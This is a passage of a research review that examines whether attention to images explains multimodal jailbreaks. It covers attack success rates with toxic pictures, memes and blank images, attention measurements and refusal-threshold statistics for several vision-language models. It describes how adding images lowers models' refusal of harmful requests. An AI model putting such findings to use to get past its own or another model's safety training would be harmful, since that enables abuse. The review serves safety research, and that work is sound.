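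Cao and colleagues' main example is a question to LLaVA-1.5 about whether a cricket bat is under the batter's body. The correct answer is no, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58. They applied the model's output layer to the hidden state at each depth to see which answer was more likely there. The image's share of attention stayed high as "yes" became the more likely answer, and it peaked at the layer that produced the wrong word. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, although it is only one question.

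They also looked at hallucinated answers from part of MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions. The layer with the largest share of attention on the image favoured the correct answer in only 7.7% of cases. The layer where attention was spread most smoothly over the image favoured it in 43% of cases. They measured smoothness by comparing each patch's weight with those of its neighbours.

The model's final answers to all of these questions were wrong, so the gap is a difference between layers and doesn't show whether the image gets more attention in correct answers than in hallucinated ones. The 43% could also come from a layer with no preference, which would land on the correct answer to a yes/no question about half the time. High attention to the image evidently doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it still carries some information. Cao and colleagues built a correction that picks out a suspect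 layer and subtracts some of its preferences from the final prediction. Picking the layer by its share of attention to the image lowered LLaVA-1.5's average hallucination score from 32.7 to 30.4, while picking it by the unevenness of attention lowered the score to 26.2.

Mann and colleagues made the missing comparison between right and wrong answers. They recorded attention in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL on 3,090 questions and tested whether sharply focused attention predicts a correct answer. Correctness had almost no correlation with the number of separate attention clusters (0.001) or with how widely attention was spread (−0.012). A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier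 trained on one hidden state reached 0.956.

But when Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Attention can be necessary for an answer without predicting whether the answer is right, because the model may need the same patches for right and wrong answers. The jailbreak hypothesis is about how much attention the picture receives in total. Mann and colleagues' measurements of the shape of attention don't test it, because they first rescaled attention within the picture to add up to 1, which removes any difference in the total.

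### What attention maps get right

Some attention maps pass fairly demanding tests. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), a model trained to examine a picture in steps answered 83.8% of questions correctly on V*, a benchmark that depends on visual detail. Hiding the regions with the most attention cut its accuracy to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%, so most of the drop depended on which regions were hidden. However, the attention comes from a module that the developers added to find relevant regions, and ordinary LLaVA heads may not be as informative.

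*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the model's deep layers often focused on the part of the picture that contained the evidence, even when the model answered incorrectly. Highlighting those regions improved the answers without further training. Attention is therefore a good guide to where the evidence is, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model will use it.

Some failures may also come from measuring attention at the wrong position. Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, argue that earlier words of an answer distort the attention of later ones. For example, the attention for "neck" in "duck neck" fell on the wing. They instead took attention from the words of the prompt and subtracted the pattern shared by nearby formatting tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, 9.67% of the resulting map fell inside the correct part of the object, compared with 8.47% for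 the best older method. The gain is small, and a map that falls on the right object is only a plausible explanation until someone tests whether that attention affects the output. But the result is another reason to prefer reading attention at a fixed position before the answer begins.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) systematically removed image tokens to estimate how much each one mattered. The tokens with high attention often included the important ones, but also many that made no difference. High attention is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist tokens, but experiments are still needed to identify which of them matter.

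### Four tests for the jailbreak hypothesis

These disputes suggest what it would take to show that a shift of attention toward the image explains an unsafe answer.

**Attention should predict the outcome of individual prompts.** Suppose toxic images have an average attention share of 0.25 and an attack success rate of 40%, while harmless images have a share of 0.20 and a success rate of 20%. Attention and compliance are both higher for toxic images, but if the answered and refused requests within each group have the same average share, attention doesn't help predict which requests the model will answer. Any other difference between the groups, such as the presence of people or writing, would explain the gap in success rates equally well.

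*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) makes the right comparison by measuring attention just before a model obeys or disobeys a text instruction not to use a certain word. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.012 of the attention when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it disobeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few decisive heads, but the average share clearly didn't distinguish the two outcomes.

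**The shift in attention should have the same direction across models.** If toxic images raise the share of attention on image tokens in one model and lower it in another, while both models become easier to jailbreak, a rise in that share can't be the general explanation. Agreement between two models is weak evidence, since two random shifts would have the same direction half the time. Agreement between models that share an image encoder or a language model is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models.

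**Altering attention should change the outcome.** To test this, the researcher keeps the request and the image the same, changes only the attention weights, and measures whether the refusal rate changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies, so the altered weights should stay within the range the model produces on real inputs.

**Changing the pattern should affect the outcome more than a matched control does.** *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) describes a simple version of this test for text classifiers, which deletes either the highest attention weight or a random one and counts how often each deletion changes the decision. Deleting the highest weight changed the decision more often, although in many cases neither deletion changed it. For jailbreaks, a control should move the same amount of attention at the same layers, but to or from tokens that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.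 It should also damage the model about as much as the tested change does, because a model that produces nonsense doesn't refuse either. Chen, Zhao and colleagues got invalid answers from LLaVA just by deleting half of its system prompt.

Failing a test doesn't always rule out the hypothesis. Mann and colleagues' results show how attention could fail as a predictor and still be necessary, and a shift that appears in only one model might still explain that model's failures. The causal claim depends on the last two tests, because without them a correlation between attention and compliance could hold for every prompt and model and still be a side effect of something else.

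### How much of the effect passes through attention

Even if altering attention changes some answers, the attention shift might account for only a small part of the picture's effect. Mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. All of a picture's effect on the answer trivially passes through attention, so the step here has to be defined as the change in the attention weights, separate from the content those weights carry.

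In principle, a researcher could separate the effect of the attention shift from the toxic image's other effects by showing the model a toxic image while forcing it to use the attention weights from a harmless one. Suppose LLaVA answers 20% of unsafe requests when the image is harmless, 40% when it is toxic, and 35% when it is toxic but the attention weights come from the harmless image. The toxic image raises the rate by 20 percentage points, and 15 of those remain without the attention shift, so the shift accounts for 5 points, or a quarter of the effect.

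The reverse experiment, which combines a harmless image with the toxic image's weights, may give a different answer because weights and content multiply. For example, if an image token's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and its value rises from 1 to 3, its contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a total effect of 0.7. Undoing only the change in weight lowers the contribution by 0.3 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.3, or 43% of the total effect. Making only the change in weight, with the value still at 1, raises the contribution by 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, or 14%. Both figures are correct, so a study has to report which experiment it ran. The reverse experiment is the better test of the idea that a picture, regardless of its content, works by drawing attention away from the words.

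Copying attention weights from one image to another is awkward because the same patch position may show a face in one and a petal in the other. A less disruptive method changes only the image's total share of attention and keeps the proportions within the image and within the text. To raise the image's share from 0.20 to 0.30, the researcher multiplies every image weight by 1.5 and every text weight by 0.875.

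Most researchers use a blunter tool, attention blocking, which sets the chosen weights to zero. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive an estimate of its effect on the model's score for a word. If a head gives weights *A*ⱼ to a set *R* of image tokens, then blocking them lowers the score by about

$$\Delta\approx\frac{\sum_{j\in R}A_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

where *G*ⱼ is how fast the word's score rises with the weight on token *j*, and *Ḡ* is the average of these rates over all tokens, weighted by attention. A large weight has little effect if the token is no more useful than the average one. Wahba and colleagues use this estimate to choose the heads that matter for each word. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, they kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. In six models, blocking the image attention of the chosen heads affected the predicted word more than blocking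 heads chosen in five other ways. Attention weights do help to explain an output here, but only in combination with a measure of what they do.

Blocking attention to the image tokens in a jailbreak removes the image's content, but it also strengthens the text, because softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the image's share was 0.20, every remaining weight is multiplied by 1/0.80 = 1.25. If the model then refuses again, the reason could be either the missing image content or the stronger text. Blocking is also a much larger change than the one in the hypothesis, since it lowers the image's share from 0.20 to 0, while a toxic image might only raise it from 0.20 to 0.25.

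## Attention recorded with harmless, toxic and meme images

Few researchers have recorded attention while varying how harmful the image is. Nandi and colleagues did so for two LLaVA models given unsafe requests, in a supplement to their jailbreak study. Their measurement is the closest thing to a direct test of the jailbreak hypothesis. Toxic images and memes received more attention than harmless images in one model and less in the other.

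### The requests, the pictures and the scores

The requests came from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions for research on harmful answers. Some of its questions are innocent, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, so Nandi and colleagues drew 200 at random, asked three annotators to rate the toxicity of each from 0 to 1, and kept the 100 with the highest average ratings. They used Google's image search to find the harmless pictures (animals, birds and flowers) and the toxic ones.

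They then paired unsafe requests with each type of image and plotted "average cross-attention scores", meaning text-to-image attention, across the layers of LLaVA-1.5 (built on Vicuna-7B) and LLaVA-1.6 (built on Mistral-7B).

In LLaVA-1.5, toxic images gradually drew more attention than harmless ones, and memes drew at least as much as harmless images from the first layer on. In LLaVA-1.6, toxic images and memes both drew consistently less attention than harmless images.

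The difference for memes starts early, which is a reason to doubt that their harmfulness caused it. In the first layer, each word's query comes from that word alone, because no attention has yet combined it with the rest of the request. The image tokens have already been through CLIP, so they may carry some of a meme's meaning, but they probably also reflect that the picture contains writing. Nandi and colleagues didn't include harmless memes, which would have shown whether writing is enough to attract the attention.

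### Success rates for the same kinds of picture

Nandi and colleagues also measured how often the models gave harmful answers to unsafe requests when the input was only the request and a picture. They included a third model, MiniGPT4, but report no attention scores for it.

| Model | Harmless image | Toxic image | Meme | Toxic minus harmless | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
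| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna-7B) | 21% | 39% | 36% | 18 points | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral-7B) | 9% | 11% | 9% | 2 points | 0.5 |
| MiniGPT4 | 25% | 26% | 23% | 1 point | 0.2 |

The last column is a rough estimate, since Nandi and colleagues give no error bars. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each based on *n* requests, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

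For LLaVA-1.5, with 100 requests, the standard error is √(0.21 × 0.79/100 + 0.39 × 0.61/100) ≈ 0.064. The gap of 0.18 is therefore about 2.8 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The meme gap of 0.15 is about 2.4 standard errors. For LLaVA-1.6, the standard error is 0.042 and the gap between toxic and harmless images is 0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.10.

The formula assumes one outcome per request, but Nandi and colleagues averaged over ten runs. The benefit of this depends on how random the answers are. If a model always does the same thing with a given request, ten runs are no more informative than one. If every request has the same chance of success on every run, ten runs of 100 requests are as informative as 1,000 requests, and the standard errors shrink by a factor of √10. The LLaVA-1.5 gap would then be about 9 standard errors, but the LLaVA-1.6 gap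 would still be only 1.5. Using the same requests with every type of picture also tends to make the gaps more precise. So 2.8 standard errors is probably an underestimate for LLaVA-1.5, and the LLaVA-1.6 result looks inconclusive either way.

None of this accounts for uncertainty from the choice of pictures. A different set of toxic pictures might have given a different gap, and Nandi and colleagues don't describe how they matched pictures to requests.

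### Do the attention scores support the claim about memes?

Nandi and colleagues write that their attention result "endorses the hypothesis" that memes can be as effective as toxic images in a jailbreak. They say this right after describing LLaVA-1.6, where memes and toxic images both drew less attention than flowers and birds.

Within each model, memes and toxic images shifted attention in the same direction. But two kinds of image can receive similar attention without having similar effects on refusal, or any effect at all. The inference depends on a link between attention and jailbreak success, and there are two obvious candidates.

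More attention to the image may make attacks more successful. This fits LLaVA-1.5, where attention and success both rose. If it also held in LLaVA-1.6, toxic images and memes should have been less effective than harmless images, but the success rates were 11% for toxic images, 9% for memes and 9% for harmless images. These results don't rule out the explanation, because even if toxic images had halved the 9% rate, the drop would have been only about 1.3 standard errors, too small for a study of this size to detect reliably.

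LLaVA-1.6 showed no clear increase in the number of requests it answered with toxic images and memes compared with harmless pictures. It should have answered more if any unusual amount of attention, high or low, disrupts refusal.

The success rates are better evidence about memes than the attention scores are. In LLaVA-1.5, the success rate with memes was within 3 points of the rate with toxic images, a difference of less than half a standard error, so it is fair to call them "similar". But the 95% interval runs from memes being 10 points more effective to 16 points less effective, so the result doesn't establish that they are equally effective. In LLaVA-1.6, memes were about as effective as toxic images, but both were only about as effective as a picture of a flower.

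Comparing the two models gives a better argument for the jailbreak hypothesis from the same data. Attention to harmful pictures rose in the model where they clearly helped the attacker and fell in the model where they didn't, which is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. But this is only one comparison, and the two models also differ in their language models and in how they divide up pictures. Either difference could account for both results.

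### What the supplement leaves out

The researchers report only averages for each type of image. Comparing individual prompts would be much more informative. With toxic images, LLaVA-1.5 answered about 39 of the 100 requests harmfully. By recording both the attention and the answer for each prompt, the researchers could have checked whether those prompts had more attention on the image than the other 61, without any new images or requests.

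They also don't define their score, which could be the attention share or the attention per token, or say at which token position they measured it. For their plots of hidden states, they stopped the model after one generated token. If they did the same here, the length of the answer can't have distorted the scores.

The type of prompt is slightly uncertain. The main text mentions the attention result while discussing images shown without a request, but the supplement describes unsafe requests paired with images. The supplement is probably right because it is more specific.

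Finally, the attention scores come without error bars. A score that is "consistently lower" across the layers is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the layers aren't independent. They all process the same pictures and requests, and each layer starts from the output of the one before. A few harmless pictures that happened to attract a lot of attention could raise the curve for harmless pictures at every layer.

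### Why the direction might have reversed

One possible cause is the number of image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 turns every picture into 576 tokens, so token count can't explain its result. In LLaVA-1.6, the count depends on the picture's shape. If the toxic images and memes usually produced more tokens than the pictures of animals and flowers, the attention per token could have fallen even while the image's total share rose.

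For example, suppose a harmless picture has 1,728 tokens and a share of 0.20, and a toxic one has 2,880 tokens and a share of 0.24. The toxic picture receives a fifth more attention from the text, but 28% less per token. If Nandi and colleagues measured the share instead of attention per token, token count could explain their result only if harmful pictures produced fewer tokens.

Nobody has tested this explanation. If LLaVA-1.6 still gave less attention to harmful pictures of the same shape as the harmless ones, token count couldn't be the reason.

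The difference could also come from the language model, since Vicuna and Mistral learned different queries and keys and may have different attention sinks. Testing a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Vicuna would help separate the two explanations. The language model would be the more likely cause if that version behaved like LLaVA-1.5, and the way LLaVA-1.6 divides images would be the more likely cause if it behaved like the Mistral version.

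### Harmful pictures with harmless instructions

Guo and colleagues had already measured attention in LLaVA with a different type of prompt, pairing harmless instructions with safe and unsafe images from the VLGuard dataset. LLaVA attended more to the unsafe images than to the safe ones. They present this as a reason vision-language models describe harmful pictures in harmful ways, even when the user asks only for a description.

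Guo and colleagues also checked whether the instruction affected attention to the image. VLGuard pairs each safe image with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, so they could change only the request. The attention weights on the image were nearly identical for both instructions. They conclude that the harmfulness of the image, rather than that of the request, causes the extra attention.

The check on instructions supports only part of this conclusion. Because it keeps the image fixed, it shows that the request makes little difference, but it can't show which feature of an unsafe image attracts attention. VLGuard includes photographs as well as pictures of text, and if its unsafe images contain more writing or more people than its safe ones, either could be the cause. The check also seems to involve only safe images, because VLGuard has no safe instructions for its unsafe ones. When Guo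 and colleagues paired unsafe images with harmless instructions, they presumably used a neutral request for a description, as they do elsewhere in the paper.

The models rarely refused either safe or unsafe requests. The three LLaVA models that Guo and colleagues examine most closely had attack success rates of 78% to 87% on unsafe instructions with safe images. With so few refusals, attention to the image should be similar for safe and unsafe requests whether or not it affects refusal, so the near-identical weights are not evidence against the jailbreak hypothesis. As with Nandi and colleagues, the useful comparison would be between the unsafe requests that the model answered and the ones it refused.

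There is also a puzzle about the reading position. Guo and colleagues write that they measured attention from the "[CLS] token" of LLaVA. Some networks, including BERT, add a token with this name to collect a summary of the whole input. The language models in LLaVA don't have one, which leaves a few possibilities:

- It could mean the last input token, which would be a sensible choice.
- It could mean the special token at the beginning of the sequence. That token comes before the image, so its attention share would always be zero.
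- It could mean the [CLS] token inside CLIP, the image encoder. CLIP never receives the instruction, so its attention would be exactly the same for safe and unsafe requests, and the check would be meaningless.

The last input token seems the most likely interpretation. Guo and colleagues describe the weights as "nearly identical" rather than identical, which suggests that the instruction had at least some influence. Still, the interpretations differ enough that anyone repeating the measurement would need the code.

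They don't specify which LLaVA they measured, either. Their other experiments in the same part of the paper use LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna and LLaVA-1.6 with Mistral or Llama 3. If the attention result comes from LLaVA-1.5, it matches what Nandi and colleagues found for that model. If it comes from the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6, the two studies have conflicting results for the same model.

Guo and colleagues' attack success rates on VLGuard suggest that the LLaVA version could matter. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attacks succeeded slightly more often with unsafe images (90%) than with safe images and unsafe instructions (87%). In the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6, they succeeded less often with unsafe images (71% against 78%). These differences have the same signs as the attention differences in Nandi and colleagues' study. This is weak evidence at best, because the unsafe images come with different instructions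 from the safe ones, which could explain the gaps by themselves, and the attention scores and success rates come from separate datasets.

### When the more effective picture gets less attention

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared danger images, which show something hazardous, with authority documents, which are official-looking papers that appear to authorise the task. Both kinds of image relate to the harmful request. In Gemma-3-12B, a newer model from Google, the authority documents were more effective despite looking less harmful. Attacks succeeded 72% of the time with them and 65% with danger images.

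Wang and colleagues measured attention from the last input token, just before the answer begins, at the layer where the hidden states for the two kinds of picture began to differ most sharply. There, the token gave less attention to the image when it was an authority document, and also less to the words that name the harmful task. More attention to the authority documents would be expected if an image works by drawing attention to itself.

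The lower attention to the harmful words fits one version of the jailbreak hypothesis, in which the model complies because it gives less weight to the part of the request that should trigger a refusal. But under that hypothesis the attention should also shift to the image, and here attention to the image fell too. Since attention weights add up to 1, other tokens must have gained. These include the rest of the request, the chat formatting and any text sinks, but Wang and colleagues don't report which of them gained.

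Token count is less of a concern for Gemma-3 than for LLaVA-1.6, because Gemma-3 normally represents an image with 256 tokens regardless of its shape. Wang and colleagues refer to attention on "special visual tokens", which could mean all the image tokens or only the markers that surround them. If it means the markers, the result provides little evidence about attention to the image itself.

Their choice of layer and prompts also limits the conclusion. They used layer 42, which stood out in their analysis of hidden states, but their plots show that attention patterns vary from layer to layer. The prompts came from a subset in which authority documents "play a prominent role". If that means the documents were especially effective with those prompts, the difference might be smaller or absent in a random sample.

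Wang and colleagues say that the attention pattern and the hidden states together explain, at the level of the model's internals, why authority documents have a greater effect. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't change the attention to see whether the answers changed. It is still a counterexample to the idea that more effective pictures always receive more attention.

### Attention to a hazard that the model misses

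Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, compare individual cases, which the jailbreak measurements do not. However, they used a different task, asking models to judge whether a picture and a request are safe together and to answer only "Yes" or "No". The dangerous combinations consist of harmless parts, such as a picture of a red traffic light and the question "Can I cross now?"

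They built 60 pairs of pictures that differ only inside one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one picture and red in the other. For each pair, they also asked a simple question about the region, such as whether the light is red. This let them separate hazards that a model couldn't see from hazards it saw but judged safe. Across Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they found 59 cases in which the model judged both pictures safe, even though it correctly identified the hazard when asked directly.

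They then measured attention from the text after the image, leaving out the last token, in the layers where this text takes in information from the picture. Their measure is the region's share of the attention inside the image, divided by its share of the image tokens:

$$r=\frac{\text{attention to the region}/\text{attention to the whole image}}{\text{tokens in the region}/\text{tokens in the whole image}}$$

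If the region contains 4% of the image tokens and gets 4% of the image's attention, *r* is 1. If it gets 2%, *r* is 0.5. Dividing by the number of tokens makes *r* easier to compare across models, since a picture can have 1,792 tokens in InternVL3 and only 256 in Gemma-3.

| Model | Median *r*, hazard judged correctly | Median *r*, hazard seen but judged safe | *p*-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.0005 |
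| InternVL3-8B | 2.20 | 1.26 | 0.016 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.065 |

In all three models, attention from the text to the hazard was lower when the model wrongly judged the picture safe. The difference in Gemma-3 alone could be due to chance, but the pooled result is very unlikely to be (*p* = 0.000003). The size and position of the hazards don't seem to explain the difference, since the missed regions were no smaller than the others and no further from the centre of the picture.

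This result may be compatible with the jailbreak hypothesis, even though it seems to show the reverse, with more attention to the dangerous content going with the safer response. *r* describes how attention is distributed within the image, not how much attention the image takes from the text. If an image's total share rose from 0.20 to 0.30 and the hazard kept the same fraction of it, *r* wouldn't change. An image could therefore draw more attention overall while the dangerous part still received little of it.

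The attention may also have little to do with the hazard itself. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the text attended less to the same region even in the safe version of the missed pairs, which had no hazard. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues conclude that the scene and the request determine where the text attends. Some hazards are in places where the request doesn't direct the model's attention.

The researchers tested whether more attention would help. In each layer of the same window, they multiplied the region's attention weights by 16 before rescaling all the weights to sum to 1. The models then caught 19 of the 59 missed hazards, compared with 10 when the researchers boosted the same number of random image tokens. This test, with its matched control, is better evidence than a correlation. But the boost would raise a region with 1% of a word's attention to about 14%, while the natural difference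 between caught and missed hazards was less than a factor of two. The experiment shows that attention to the hazard can change the verdict, but not that the natural difference is large enough to do so.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues estimated which image tokens would push the text most strongly towards an "unsafe" verdict, and boosted attention to only those tokens. This caught 32 of the 59 hazards. Boosting attention to all image tokens, which is closest to raising the image's total share of attention, caught at most 18. For this task, which image tokens receive attention seems to matter more than how much total attention the image receives.

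Their results also affect how to interpret the measurement in *MMJailBench*, since both studies include Gemma-3-12B. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that the last input token gets the verdict mainly from the text after the image, which has already absorbed the relevant information, so direct attention to the image is hardly necessary at that point. If the same holds for jailbreaks, attention from the last token to the image would be a poor measure of the image's influence in this model, and Wang and colleagues' finding about the harmful words would be the more interesting part of their result.

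### Comparing the directions

Only one of these measurements, from LLaVA-1.5, shows both more attention to harmful images and a clear increase in successful attacks. In LLaVA-1.6, attention fell and the attack success rate barely changed. In Gemma-3, the type of image that was more effective in attacks received less attention. More attention to the image therefore can't be a general sign that a model is about to give an unsafe answer, although it might still be one in LLaVA-1.5.

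These results can't be compared just by counting how many agree, because the measurements were taken at different positions and with different measures, and the pictures play different roles. In Nandi and colleagues' study, the request is already dangerous and the picture adds at most a toxic atmosphere. In the traffic-light example, the danger is visible only in the picture, so a model that ignores the picture can't recognise it.

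Attention to image tokens may not consistently make jailbreaks more or less likely. Attention to a picture of a weapon could help a model recognise a dangerous situation, or it could supply details for a harmful answer. The effect would depend on what later layers do with the information. The attention weight would be the same in both cases, so the total share of attention can't distinguish between them.

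Attention to the image can still affect refusal. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to a blank image, refusal moved back towards its text-only level in four models, including two LLaVA models. But a blank image has no harmful content to attract attention, so any effect it has on refusal must come from a different mechanism than the one hypothesized for toxic images.

The table sets out what each group measured. "Outcome" means the behaviour that the researchers recorded for the same kinds of prompt.

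| Study | Model | Reading position | Measure | Direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nandi and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna-7B) | Text, exact position not given | Average "cross-attention score" | Higher for toxic images; equal or higher for memes | Attack success 21% with harmless images, 39% with toxic images, 36% with memes |
| Nandi and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral-7B) | Text, exact position not given | Average "cross-attention score" | Lower for toxic images and memes | Attack success 9%, 11% and 9% |
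| Guo and colleagues | LLaVA, version not given | "[CLS] token" | Attention weights on image tokens | Higher for unsafe images; nearly equal for safe and unsafe instructions | None recorded alongside attention |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | Last input token | Attention to "special visual tokens" at one layer | Lower for authority documents than for danger images | Attack success 72% with authority documents, 65% with danger images |
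| Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B, Gemma-3-12B | Text after the image, except the last token | Hazard's share of image attention, divided by its share of image tokens | Lower when the model misses a hazard it can see | Unsafe combination judged safe |

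## How much an image changes refusal

Explaining jailbreaks through attention requires knowing how much the model's behaviour changes and what causes the change. The most useful tests keep the request fixed and vary only the picture. Their results depend heavily on the baseline, since a meme can be compared with no picture, a blank one or an ordinary photograph.

### Memes compared with no picture

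Lee and colleagues built their meme test, MemeSafetyBench, from public research collections. One language model sorted the memes by type of harm, and another wrote instructions for each meme, such as a request for fake news or a scam email. Of the resulting pairs, 46,599 contain a harmful request and 3,831 a harmless one. Lee and colleagues gave the instructions to 14 models with 1 to 38 billion parameters, with and without the meme, and used a classifier to label whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

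In all 14 models, adding the meme lowered refusal of harmful instructions and raised the rate of harmful answers. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Refusal, text only | Refusal, with meme | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, with meme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.9% | 9.6% | 31.1% | 75.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (Vicuna) | 50.0% | 11.3% | 35.8% | 66.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (Mistral) | 28.4% | 16.1% | 56.4% | 68.5% |
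| InternVL2.5-8B | 81.9% | 58.3% | 8.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90.2% | 79.5% | 1.9% | 8.8% |

The Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6 loses over three quarters of its refusals, similar to LLaVA-1.5, which also uses Vicuna. The Mistral version loses 43%. This suggests that the size of the drop depends more on the language model than on how LLaVA-1.6 divides up images. It also makes the language model a more plausible cause of the reversal in Nandi and colleagues' attention scores.

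Harmful answers don't always complete the task. When shown memes, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers 75% of the time but completed only 46% of the harmful tasks. On harmless instructions, its completion rate fell from 81% to 57% when the meme was present. The meme seems to distract the model as well as make it less likely to refuse.

Lee and colleagues also compared memes with other pictures, using 514 instructions and five models. The average refusal rate was 54.6% with no picture, 39.7% with harmful text rendered as an image, 33.2% with a synthetic harmful scene, 31.3% with a scene and text together, and 26.3% with a meme. The rate of harmful answers rose in the same order, from 31.6% with no picture to 59.0% with a meme.

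Lee and colleagues conclude that memes are better at getting past a model's safety training than the artificial images in earlier tests. But the comparison favours memes, because GPT-4o wrote each instruction to fit its meme, while they drew the other pictures at random from a matching category of an older benchmark. A picture that fits the request may work better whether or not it is a meme. In the Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6, the refusal rate was 10.7% with synthetic scenes and 9.1% with memes, a difference of less than one standard error.

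The test also has no blank image or ordinary photograph for comparison. About three quarters of the average drop in refusal already occurs with the synthetic scenes, and some or all of that part of the drop could come from having any image in the input.

### A blank image can account for most of the effect

In an earlier test of LLaVA, a blank image increased unsafe answers almost as much as a photograph did. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, used 1,110 malicious requests, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model didn't need for its answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests as plain text, 56.9% with a blank image and 61.5% with the photograph.

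When Liu and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written caption, the unsafe rate was only 5.5%, so the caption alone had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the unsafe rate was higher with the blank image than with the photograph (38.5% against 31.8%).

These percentages depend on the requests used. On a second set, which contained jailbreak prompts from the internet, the blank image raised the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B only from 12.7% to 23.9%. Without an image, the model already answered more of these requests than of the first set.

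Because all of the requests were harmful, the results also don't show whether the model became more willing to answer everything or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Measuring the refusal threshold

Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a blank image to 655 harmful requests and to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as how to make up a convincing online persona for a prank. None of the requests mentions an image.

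The measure comes from signal detection theory, which is used to study decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a model scores each request by how dangerous it seems and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. If an image raises the threshold, the model refuses fewer requests of both kinds. If the image makes the two kinds harder to tell apart, the model refuses fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones.

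Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. The threshold *c* and the separation *d*′ between the groups are

$$c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2},\qquad d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

A lower *c* means more refusal. Zhang and colleagues report the threshold shift as *c* for text only minus *c* with the image, so a positive shift means the image makes the model refuse more.

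For example, one of their LLaVA-1.5 models refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones as plain text. The *z* values are 0.30 and −0.81, which gives *c* ≈ 0.25 and *d*′ = 1.11. With a blank image, it refused 29.3% and 4.8%, which gives *c* ≈ 1.10 and *d*′ = 1.12. The model still distinguished the two groups about as well as before, but the threshold shift of −0.85 means that a request had to seem much more harmful before the model refused it.

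They tested 17 models in 22 settings, because five of the models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off. The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, meaning that the 95% interval for the shift excluded zero. The threshold became stricter in ten of these settings and looser in seven. After correcting for the 22 comparisons, 16 of the 17 shifts remain clear.

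Adding a blank white image changes some models' refusal rates substantially. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests as text alone and 74.1% with the image. In MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning on, the refusal rate fell from 22.9% to 3.0% for the same requests and from 90.7% to 71.0% for harmful ones.

The calculation assumes that both groups of scores form bell curves of equal width, which may not be true, but the raw refusal rates support the main result without that assumption. In all 14 settings where refusal clearly changed for both harmful and harmless requests, the two rates moved in the same direction. Pixtral-12B is the clearest exception. Its refusal of harmful requests fell from 48.2% to 23.8% while its refusal of harmless ones barely moved, so much of the change was in how well it separated the two.

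Zhang and colleagues measured refusal and did not check whether the answers were harmful. They counted unhelpful or confused answers to harmful requests as non-refusals, so the drop in refusal is an upper limit on what an attacker gains.

### Two versions of LLaVA-1.5 that move in opposite directions

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) trained both the looser LLaVA-1.5 in the example and a stricter version for *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They wanted to know why LLaVA refuses less often than the language model inside it, and they found 247 harmful examples in its training data. Retraining the model without those examples produced the Clean version. For the Mixed version, they added VLGuard, their set of about 3,000 instructions with pictures and safe responses, to the training data.

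The table shows how often each version refused in Zhang and colleagues' test.

| Version and requests | Text only | Blank image | One photograph | Twenty photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean, harmful | 61.8% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Clean, harmless | 20.9% | 4.8% | 7.2% | 9.2% |
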